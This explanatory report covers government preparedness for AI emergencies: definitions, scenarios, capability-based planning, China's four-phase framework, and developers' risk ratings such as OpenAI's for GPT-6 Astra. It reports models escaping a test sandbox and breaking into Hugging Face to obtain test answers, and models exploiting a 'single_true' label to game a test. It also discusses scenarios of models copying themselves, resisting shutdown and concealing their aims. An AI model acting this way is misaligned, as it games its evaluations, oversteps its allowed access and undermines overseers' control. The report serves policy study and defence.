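# Government preparedness for AI emergencies and the use of developers' risk ratings to restrict AI models

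## What an AI emergency is and how a government might respond

An AI emergency is a threat from an artificial intelligence system that leaves a government too little time to pass a law or write a regulation, which takes months or years. A government may have only days or hours to respond to a model that can break into power grids, or to a hostile state that has a copy of that model. Governments that prepare decide in advance who will receive the warning, who will check it, and what orders they may lawfully give to the company that built the model. The subject was mostly hypothetical until 2026. That June, the US government restricted models from the developers Anthropic and OpenAI, and in July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into another company's computers during a test.

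The emphasis on time follows *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to "time-sensitive" national security threats from AI. Other definitions depend on the size of the harm. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI catastrophe as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The op-ed *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* requires severe cross-border harm that no single country can cope with. A government that waits for harm on that scale has probably missed its best chance to act. The op-ed's definition also usefully covers cases where officials only suspect that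 AI is involved, so they need not wait for forensic proof.

Slow harms fall outside the definition, however serious they are. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, classes effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks. These may matter more than any one cyberattack, but a legislature has time to debate them. The line between slow harms and emergencies is blurred, because a society could come to depend on AI so gradually that nobody notices when it can no longer switch the systems off. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the UK's risk register treats AI wholly as a slow risk, and argues that this leaves out the sudden, hard-to-predict events that most need a plan.

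### The basic terms

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet.

Deployment means making a model available for use, either to outside customers or inside the company that built it. Internal deployment comes first and is easy to overlook. According to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot*, a 2026 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the models companies were using internally in early 2026 were about two months ahead of those available to the public.

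Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. A framework is a developer's own set of rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The rules set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its protections or stop. One example is the ability to give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. The developer's judgement of which threshold a model has reached is the model's risk rating. OpenAI, for example, uses the ratings "High" and "Critical".

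Safeguards are measures that make a capable model less harmful, such as training it to refuse certain requests, limiting who may use it, monitoring its use, and securing its weights. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A very dangerous model may carry little residual risk if only twenty vetted researchers use it, under supervision. If its weights leak, most of that protection is lost, because a person who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

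### Four kinds of emergency

Wasil and colleagues worked through three scenarios, including one about loss of control. In it, a company under competitive pressure hands most of its AI research to its newest model. Progress speeds up until the staff no longer understand the experiments, and within days or months the system can copy itself elsewhere and resist shutdown. The best time for the government to step in is before progress speeds up. Wasil and colleagues recommend that, in the first 48 hours after the warning signs appear, the government halt development, secure the model's weights and bring together AI and national security experts.

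In the theft scenario, a more careful developer has paused work on a powerful model because its safeguards are not ready. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and runs the model without safeguards. In the biological scenario, a company tests a model, concludes that its refusals will hold, and publishes the weights. A few months later, somebody finds a cheap way around the refusals, and people with little training can get the model's help in making a pathogen. Wasil and colleagues focus almost entirely on prevention in these two cases, since nobody can "unrelease" weights.

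A cyberattack by AI systems belongs with these three, and it is the one that happened in 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment with no internet access. The models escaped through previously unknown software flaws, inferred that the company Hugging Face probably stored the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. No person directed the intrusion. The damage was small. Hugging Face found that the models had reached some internal datasets and credentials.

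Attacks in which people direct the AI have spread more widely. On December 5 the FBI warned that largely automated campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current official term for AI.) Earlier that week, the US cyber defence agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

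Whether the July break-in counts as loss of control depends on the definition. In the broad sense, people have lost control when they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system, and the break-in arguably qualifies. Bengio and colleagues use the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and the break-in does not come close to meeting that definition.

### From warning to restriction

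A hypothetical case shows the steps between a developer's discovery of a danger and a government's order. A developer has trained a new model, and its engineers have been using it for three weeks. On a Monday, its testers try the model on a replica of an electricity company's control network, and it breaks in without help in three of ten runs. By then the engineers have given the model passwords and network access, which they would not have done if the test had been run three weeks earlier. Such delays also happen in practice. According to CNAS, the available evidence suggests that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face intrusion only about a week afterwards, when Hugging Face described it publicly.

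By Wednesday the company has to rate the model. Its framework has two thresholds for cyberattack. At the lower one it must limit who can use the model, and at the upper one it must stop development until it has better safeguards. Three successes in ten could support either rating, but the company would lose its launch if it chose the upper one. Rating the model too low is probably the worst mistake in the sequence, because people outside the company then have no reason to look. Rating it too high holds back a useful product, and if it happens often, officials will learn to discount the warnings. Outsiders have already argued about the rating in a real case. After the July break-in, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the models may have reached a risk category at which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary pause in development.

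The company settles on the upper threshold and reports it to the government on Thursday. No official could have acted before then. Sending a report to the wrong official can waste as much time as sending it late. Wasil and colleagues imagine a staffer who receives an alarming report and does not know whom to tell, or who tells a superior who does not understand why it is alarming. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give developers 24 hours to notify a government agency, so that the agency could coordinate emergency containment. The Hugging Face case exposed a more basic gap, because the US had no federal requirements to report on internal models or incidents, as the think tank IAPS noted in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*.

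Government testers get access on Friday and run their own trials into the following week. Without these trials, the government would be acting on the claims of a company that may be mistaken or have its own motives. Testers who run the trials badly may clear a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

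On the second Wednesday a senior official has the company's rating, a test result that mostly agrees with it, and no evidence that anybody is about to attack a real grid. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of choice an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench a measure that does not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. A trigger, which is a condition the government sets in advance for starting or permitting action, would shorten the argument, but it would also bind the official to a rule that somebody wrote without knowing the facts. For loss-of-control incidents, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when to start an emergency response.

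The official orders the company to postpone the model's launch and limit internal use to a small team. Without a legal basis for the order, the government can only ask, and a company with a rival close behind may refuse. If the legal basis is doubtful, the company may get a court to suspend the order when it is most needed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommended that a UK AI bill include emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

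Nine days have now passed since the discovery, even though the company acted promptly and the officials were competent. The order still has to take effect. Engineers must close accounts, cloud providers must confirm that they host no other copies, and someone independent of the company should check that this has been done. If a thief copied the weights on day four, the order will not stop that copy from running. An order that is too broad also harms defenders, who use these models too. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, points out that when Hugging Face was attacked, it could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to analyse the intrusion. The companies' own access limits prevented it, though the essay attributes those limits to fear of a government ban.

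Two months later the electricity companies have repaired the flaws, and the developer's new monitoring catches the attack in repeat trials. The government lifts the restriction, first for a few vetted customers and then for everyone. Lifting it before the repairs would have brought back the original danger. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes the same argument about far graver incidents, in which a hostile system might leave dormant copies of itself and wait for the controls to relax. Keeping the restriction after the repairs would have cost the developer sales and kept a useful tool from its customers without improving safety.

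The Schneier on Security essay argues that access limits, export controls, mandatory off-switches and pauses are all futile, because most of them end at a national border or don't cover models that people run on their own machines, and because any American technical lead is now only a few months. This seems right as an argument against trying to keep an ability out of the world permanently. It is a weaker argument against a temporary order like the one in the example, where the government needs only a few months. But the objection is hard to answer when the weights are already public.

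### Where the idea came from

Ideas for responding to an AI emergency come partly from the planning that governments already do for other sudden dangers. In Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, Akash Wasil took as a model the US pandemic office, which runs drills, sorts out which agency does what, and advises the president directly. He objected that the US government was paying for tests of dangerous abilities without setting out what it should do when a model failed one. Wasil and colleagues would also put resident inspectors inside AI companies, like those who work inside nuclear plants. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) argues that a disaster could set back AI for decades, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear energy. The standard steps for handling an incident come from cybersecurity: detect, contain, remove the threat,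 and recover.

None of these fields is an exact model for AI emergencies. Scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand frontier models, as Wasil conceded, and the threats from AI are more varied. Pandemic planning also shows the danger of preparing too narrowly. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the resulting plans did not anticipate the symptomless spread of Covid-19. Researchers at the London institute Chatham House still favour planning, because they judge that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis. They want states to have ready-made tools.

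The other source is the "if-then commitment", which Holden Karnofsky set out in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). A company or regulator names in advance a tripwire ability and the protections that must be in place if a model turns out to have it. Nobody has to predict when that will happen. Karnofsky wrote that the scheme is weakest against anyone who obtains the weights, because they can undo the model's training to refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats open-weight models as a shared international concern for the same reason, since their risks spread irreversibly once the weights are released.

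Developers voluntarily adopted if-then commitments as the thresholds in their safety frameworks. Zhang and colleagues compare these frameworks with the four phases of China's emergency law and find that they fit the first two (prevention and preparedness, and monitoring and early warning), leaving response and recovery largely to the state. Mengesha and colleagues see the same gap elsewhere, because a developer's threshold obliges only the developer to act. Even that obligation can be conditional. Under Anthropic's policy of February 2026, any slowdown depends on verifiable measures by its rivals. Laws in California, New York and the European Union add a duty to report incidents, but The Future Society, a non-profit, says that "reporting is not response". It found no US federal plan for what happens when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

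## What governments must be able to do in an AI emergency

Planners usually rank possible emergencies by how likely they are and how much harm they would do, then prepare for those at the top of the list. Another approach is to imagine many different emergencies, work out what officials would have to be able to do in each, and build the abilities that would help in most of them. Defence planners call this capability-based planning. In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues published a small trial of it for AI.

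### The trouble with ranking threats

The UK's influenza plans show that a government can rank a risk correctly and its preparations can still fail. The UK had prepared for an influenza pandemic, but a different pandemic came. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how one failure leads to another.

Planners have less evidence about AI than about disease. Experts' forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude, and some abilities appear abruptly. The National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the UK's public register, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. These cut-offs keep the list to a workable length. But to apply the likelihood cut-off to AI, officials must estimate the probability of something that has never happened,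 and they could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. And a government that starts preparing only when a risk is two years away may not have time to pass a law and hire the people to use it.

A ranking made in 2025 would probably not have included a model that breaks into another company to find the answers to a test. Yet responding to the July break-in required fairly ordinary abilities, such as having an official who could take Hugging Face's call and a right to see OpenAI's records. The same abilities would have helped if criminals had stolen the model. CNAS (2025) draws a similar lesson from the uncertainty about AI threats and emphasizes informed policymakers and a fast response.

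Governments already plan this way for other dangers. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency derived a list of "target capabilities" from 15 imagined disasters, and in 2026 the UK government assessed 23 of its own response capabilities. But the choice of disasters can skew the list. Twelve of the 15 American disasters involved terrorism, so the list leaned towards capabilities useful against terrorism.

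### How the trial works

To avoid that kind of bias, Mengesha and colleagues chose their scenarios by a rule. They began with four classes of threat: loss of control, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each class, they picked three two-way distinctions and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the distinctions are whether anybody intends the result, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts without a person's approval. The July break-in would count as unintended, concentrated and autonomous. For loss of control, one distinction is whether AI has begun to improve itself. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team kept the most severe.

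The rule lets readers see which distinctions were chosen and object to the choice, but it does not remove bias, because somebody still has to choose. Four full sets would contain 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the library's size as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

The team then described each thing a government might do as a function applied to a target. For example, "contain" applied to "deployment" means being able to cut off a model that people are using, and "contain" applied to "compute" means being able to cut off the chips a model runs on. The team listed 65 of these pairs and calls them capabilities, though elsewhere in the field that word usually refers to what a model can do.

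A rater takes one ability and one scenario and answers up to five questions. Three have yes-or-no answers:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this ability? If not, the rater stops.
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, with no special preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

The other two, effectiveness and externalities, use a scale from 1 to 3. Effectiveness ranges from making no visible difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities are the side effects of using the ability. A 1 means that using it takes only money and effort, while a 3 means that it does harm lasting for years or harms people who faced little of the original danger.

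When a government acts can change every answer raters give. For example, cutting off a model works well only until somebody copies the weights. Raters therefore go through the scenario from the beginning and stop at the first moment when the need exists, the measure can reach its target, and a well-meaning government would know that it should act and would agree to do so. They rate the ability's effects as if the government used it then.

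The "no-regret" decision rule uses the ratings to set priorities. An ability counts in a scenario if it applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness, and scores no more than 2 for externalities. Its overall score is the share of scenarios in which it counts. The table uses invented scenarios and ratings to illustrate the calculation for one ability, cutting off a model in use.

| Invented scenario | Applicable | Effectiveness | Externalities | Counts as no-regret |
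|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model on its developer's servers attacks hospital computers on its own | Yes | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Criminals use a developer's online model to write malware | Yes | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Criminals run an open-weight model on their own machines | Yes | 1 | 2 | No |
| A model that helps run the power grid malfunctions | Yes | 3 | 3 | No |
| Spies used a model to steal files and have already finished | No | – | – | No |

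In the third scenario, the criminals' copy keeps running whatever the developer does. In the fourth, cutting off the model stops the malfunction but causes a blackout that kills patients. The ability counts in two of the five scenarios, so it scores 0.4.

A government that cares only about measures that can end a crisis would instead use the "decisive-only" rule, which requires an effectiveness of 3, and the score would fall to 0.2. If the ability to bring the right agencies together rated 2 for effectiveness and 1 for externalities in all five cases, it would score the maximum of 1.0 under the no-regret rule and zero under the decisive-only rule.

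The team also tried three other selection rules. The first admits only measures with no side effects beyond the money and effort they require. The second selects abilities that nothing else can replace. The third applies the second rule only to scenarios that threaten human extinction or something comparable.

### What the trial found

The real ratings followed much the same pattern. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries scored highest under nearly every rule. Under the decisive-only rule, the score for mobilising institutions dropped to 0.04, while the score for cutting off deployed models rose to 0.32, the highest of any ability. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that many kinds of scenarios call for coordination and few call for containment, but that containment can be decisive in those few.

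Governments can also prepare to coordinate with little effort. The team recommends that they name a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance, and check which contacts they have with AI developers, suppliers and allied regulators. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid-19 pandemic, governments built these networks while the crisis was already under way. Some of the international arrangements already exist. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and that a UN office could write protocols for cross-border incidents. Neither step would need a new treaty. But even governments that coordinate well can't stop a model unless someone involved has the authority to order it.

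The team thinks the steady ranking could let a government act before its members agree on how much risk to accept. This probably reads too much into the result. Anything that counts under the decisive-only rule also counts under the no-regret rule, because the decisive-only rule has a stricter effectiveness test and is otherwise the same. The rule against side effects overlaps with the no-regret rule in the same way. Some of the agreement between the rankings therefore follows from how the rules are defined. The shift towards containment under the decisive-only rule is more informative, since it appeared despite the overlap.

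The team rated 13 abilities and found that up to 12 of them were necessary in a single loss-of-control scenario, whereas few were necessary in biological scenarios. For loss of control, it infers that any one gap could make the whole response fail. If so, a government that built half the abilities might get little for its money. However, the definition of "necessary" makes a high count more likely by including abilities that matter only because another necessary measure depends on them. One long chain of dependent steps can therefore account for many of the 12. In practice, a missing ability might slow a response without ruining it. Nobody has yet rated the other 52 abilities, though, and some of those could also be necessary.

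The team judged that governments generally need to prepare 12 of the 13 abilities in advance. It put the gap between what the scenarios demand and what a government could improvise at 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks. The difference is plausible, because most governments already have agencies that deal with computer intrusions, but none has dealt with a model that resists shutdown on a large scale.

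All these numbers rest on little evidence. The team rated only 13 of its 65 abilities, gave each at most two ratings, and used its own members as raters. Covering every ability in 28 scenarios would take a single rater 1,820 assessments, each with up to five answers, and a serious study would need several raters. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the ranking as tentative. They also acknowledge that leaving out probabilities is not neutral, because it gives every scenario the same weight, so the people who assembled the library have in effect set the probabilities.

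A finance ministry also could not use the ranking to set a budget, because a very expensive measure and one that costs almost nothing both score 1 for externalities. A government can use the method to decide what to have ready, but not when to act, and the method does not measure whether any government has the abilities. The trial is decent evidence that planners could use the method for AI, but weak evidence for any particular order of priorities.

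### Gaps that earlier studies found

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues examined only three scenarios, but in far more detail. Several of their ten recommendations concern how the government would notice a danger. They want a federal agency to interview employees of frontier developers regularly, as happens in aviation and nuclear security, and they want at least one hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. A hotline is a cheap way to help employees who see a danger but do not know whom to tell, provided they know the hotline exists.

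They also found that the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of how ready the country is for disasters, did not cover AI risks. They recommend formal plans for specific scenarios, with triggers for activating them, and a dedicated unit that would forecast dangerous abilities and alert the president's national security advisers. Agencies would need a clearer division of responsibilities, since an AI emergency might not clearly belong to any one of them. Developers would have to set up protections for a powerful model's weights before building it.

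Much of this matches the top items on the 2026 trial's list. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Mengesha and colleagues drew on the 2024 study when choosing their threat classes and list of functions. Still, naming a lead agency and staffing a telephone line cost so little that a government hardly needs stronger evidence to justify them.

RAND's July 2025 study of loss of control found that governments and developers do not agree on which AI abilities could lead to it or which warning signs matter most. Detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, and outsiders validate little of this work. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not contain a capable model, and containment may fail completely if the model gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. RAND recommends that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria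 for detecting it, track computing resources, and protect employees who raise concerns. It also recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

Two groups have tried to supply the missing definitions and thresholds. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared 12 loss-of-control scenarios from the literature by how much harm they would do and how hard they would be to stop. They distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and human extinction is the main example. They set the line between the first two at the level of economic damage that US agencies use to identify national-level events.

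That line would help a government decide which incidents its national emergency office should handle and which it can leave to the developer. It would also reduce false alarms, which Stix and colleagues fear could make people sceptical of the whole subject. But a line based on damage gives little warning of what is coming. The July break-in did almost no economic harm, so it would count as a deviation, yet most officials would want to hear about it at once.

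The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a graded warning scale instead. Level 2 covers isolated incidents with models in use, and Level 3 covers a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment by the AI and measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work. A government could base a trigger on a scale like this, but it would need clearer boundaries between its levels. The July break-in, for example, was a single incident, which suggests Level 2, but it did measurable harm, which is listed under Level 4. A government that waited until events clearly reached Level 4 would be acting after the harm had begun.

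### Managing a loss-of-control incident

Gruetzemacher considers what a government should do once an AI system is operating outside anyone's control, but does not cover detection. The framework is limited to extreme cases, in which regaining control is very costly or impossible. Where it is impossible, a response plan is useless, so the only sensible investment is in prevention.

Serious AI incidents can be adversarial or accidental. In an adversarial incident, an AI system works against the people who are trying to stop it. In an accidental one, systems that have no such aim interact faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a stock market flash crash. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-outs that interrupt the process and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. For adversarial incidents,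 officials would instead authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Governments could install circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, but the steps against an adversary would require authority at the level of national security decisions.

The measures come in three classes. Class 0 disrupts no more than one data centre. Class 1 restricts critical infrastructure, for example by closing parts of the cloud or of a national network. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure, including electricity, and could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher's rule is that an incident should do at least about as much damage as the measure used against it. If closing a cloud region would cost a country $20 billion, an incident that does $1 billion of damage would not justify it.

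The rule is sensible but hard to apply. Officials who count only the damage already done will act too late against a growing threat, but counting expected damage requires the kind of forecast that capability-based planning was meant to avoid. Class 2 is even harder to apply because it requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, and Gruetzemacher concedes that officials may not get that confidence quickly.

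Officials would need to know early on which type of incident they faced, an accident or one caused by an adversary, but the framework does not explain how they could tell. It also counts a society's gradual dependence on AI as an accident, although a circuit breaker seems of little use against something that takes years.

Gruetzemacher's argument about resilience is more persuasive. An official who knows that hospitals and food suppliers can survive a week without the internet will be more willing to order a shutdown than one who expects people to die. Food reserves, backup power and secure supplies of medicine therefore widen a government's options in an AI emergency. They would also help after a storm or a war, so the case for them does not depend on how dangerous AI is. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but according to Gruetzemacher no state has acted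 on their work. Other measures would prevent impossible cases. Power stations, for instance, could keep a physical off-switch that people control and no cyberattack can bypass.

### China's four phases

China uses a single framework for all emergencies and has begun to apply it to AI. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases. The first covers preventing emergencies and preparing for them, the second watching for signs of trouble and issuing warnings, the third the response itself, including rescue work, and the fourth recovery and rebuilding. Officials have used these phases for natural disasters, industrial accidents and disease outbreaks. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the phases to generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They call on companies to prepare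 for incidents, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when something goes wrong, and assess their own response afterwards.

These guidelines are not binding, but China's registration rules are. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The current standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, including prohibited content, discrimination and unfair commercial practices. Zhang and colleagues observe that the rules mainly target such harms rather than catastrophes.

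Their proposal, first published in November 2025, would require developers to file a frontier safety framework with their other documents, naming several thresholds above the model's current level of ability and what the developer would do at each one. The security assessment would also include tests for dangerous abilities, perhaps the set developed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If a later model failed one of these tests, the company and the regulator would already know what should happen and wouldn't have to negotiate it during a crisis. There is some official precedent in a February 2024 draft of the security standard, which directed developers to pay attention to long-term risks and mentioned self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons.

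The proposal's main advantage is that it uses a checkpoint China already has. But the checkpoint applies only when a company offers a model to the public, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before a regulator looked at it. The proposal also depends on companies that have been slow to write frameworks voluntarily. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, three Chinese companies each promised to publish one, but Zhang and colleagues found that none had. A legal requirement would fix that, though it could not guarantee that the thresholds were good.

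Frameworks hardly cover the response phase. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in this phase developers suspend access to the model and owners of computing hardware cut off its resources. For recovery, they recommend reviews that look for causes without assigning blame, so that staff have less reason to hide mistakes.

A small case in early 2026 gives some idea of how the Chinese state responds in practice. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act on a user's computer, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. China's national cyber response team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data, and central regulators moved swiftly to restrict its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. This was easier than stopping a private developer, because the regulators were giving orders to bodies that the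 state already controlled.

### How many countries are ready

The broadest comparison so far is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It grades 24 countries on 22 aspects of AI governance, using public documents up to August 31, 2026. It found relatively stable arrangements for responding to AI incidents in around 40% of the countries, or about ten.

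To reach that standard, a country needed an emergency plan or procedure that covers AI and a supporting arrangement, such as coordination between agencies or a review after an incident. It also had to have either handled a real AI incident or held an exercise since 2024. The results do not include a separate count of countries that have a plan, so more than ten may have one.

The comparison also suggests that governments are better at monitoring AI risks than at acting on them. About two-thirds of the countries had stable arrangements for monitoring, but only around a quarter had them for reporting incidents and about a fifth for controlling risky deployments, which includes being able to suspend or withdraw a system. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders. This may be one of the more serious gaps, since joint action with other countries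 ranked near the top in the trial by Mengesha and colleagues.

The 40% figure could be wrong in either direction. The researchers did not count general cybersecurity rules that fail to mention AI, even if officials would use them in an AI emergency, and they could not count secret plans. Where they found no evidence, they recorded a "no". All of this would make countries look less prepared than they are. But the World Internet Conference defines an AI incident broadly, as any event in which an AI system contributes to harm such as injury or loss of property. A country could earn a high grade by handling a wave of deepfake fraud well and still have no means of stopping a dangerous frontier model.

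## How developers rate the danger of their own models

A government will often first learn about a dangerous model from a rating by the company that built it. The company chooses which dangers to look for, defines the levels, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. Officials who hear that a model is rated "Critical" therefore need to know how the company reached that rating and what it covers.

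### From a danger to a rating

A developer first has to choose which dangers to rate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria. AI must plausibly be able to cause the harm, and tests must be able to track how close a model is to causing it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. And it must either happen at once or have no practical remedy. Three dangers meet the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. A grave danger can go unrated because it is hard to test for. For example, OpenAI does not rate models for help with nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can fully study that subject without classified information.

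OpenAI defines two levels for each danger. A model is "High" if it makes an existing kind of attack much more likely or more damaging, and "Critical" if it makes an unprecedented kind of attack possible. In biology, a High model meaningfully helps someone with basic training make a known pathogen. A Critical model lets an expert develop a dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

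OpenAI begins with automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached the level. The company aims to test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker would try to get around the refusals. It treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release. If the scores are worrying, OpenAI can commission slower studies, such as trials in which people attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help.

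The biological tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much judgement these ratings involve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives results for four tests of laboratory know-how. Astra scored 56% on virology problems, far above the 31% threshold, which represents a strong human expert. It passed a test on mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures but failed one on mistakes in published procedures. On the fourth test, Astra scored 63% against a threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions, and its score rises to 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. OpenAI counted this as a pass, making three passes out of four, and treated the model as High as a precaution.

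The evidence on the Critical level in biology is weaker. OpenAI used four tests, three of them new, and set provisional thresholds for the new ones using a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra did not reach any of the four thresholds. OpenAI also retired an older test, in which a model had to pick from groups of five proteins the ones that would bind to a target. Only one protein in each group would bind, and the model was not supposed to know that. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred it from a label in the test software that contained "single_true".

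A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all this. It can decide that the model has reached a level, decide that it has not, or ask for more study, and it does not need proof to decide that the model has reached a level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, says that the company has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. Officials should therefore ask whether a rating means that testers saw the ability or only that they could not rule it out.

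Staff also write a report on safeguards. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the risk that remains. The committee then recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, appoints the committee's members, and can act without them. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI may consult outside experts, but the framework does not require any outsider to agree.

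### Ability and remaining risk

A capability rating describes what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, while a judgement of residual risk takes the safeguards into account. OpenAI therefore did not contradict itself when it gave Astra its highest rating for cyberattack and concluded that the model was safe enough to release.

Officials who take a "Critical" rating to mean that a model is too dangerous to release might ban one that is doing little harm and helping many defenders. They might also assume that a model judged safe to release is harmless, and so not ask how well the company guards the weights, although a theft would undo most of the safeguards.

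The risk also varies between users of the same model. OpenAI gives vetted security workers looser limits through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It tested how often Astra would build a working demonstration of an attack, which defenders use to check whether a flaw matters. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under the ordinary limits and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The rating was Critical in both cases. An official would learn more about the public's exposure from a list of the organisations with Daybreak Blue, and an account of how OpenAI vets them, than from the rating.

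### The rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI defines a model as Critical for cyberattack if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many important and well-protected ("hardened") systems. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

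On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the rating on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later. The August notice was much more useful to governments than the confirmed rating because it gave them almost four weeks before the release to ask for access and warn the operators of vulnerable systems.

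Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench was weaker evidence than it looked, because the model's training data probably included some of the flaws tested. ExploitBench is a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs the code on web pages in Google's Chrome browser. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used one from a later year that it had memorized. OpenAI then tested Astra on 20 flaws that had become public only after its training data ended. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

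The strongest evidence came from laboratory attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra could run up to 64 assistant agents at once. After 29 hours it broke out of a browser's protections, but the experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also found a way, in less than 12 hours, for an ordinary user of a hardened operating system to take full control of the machine.

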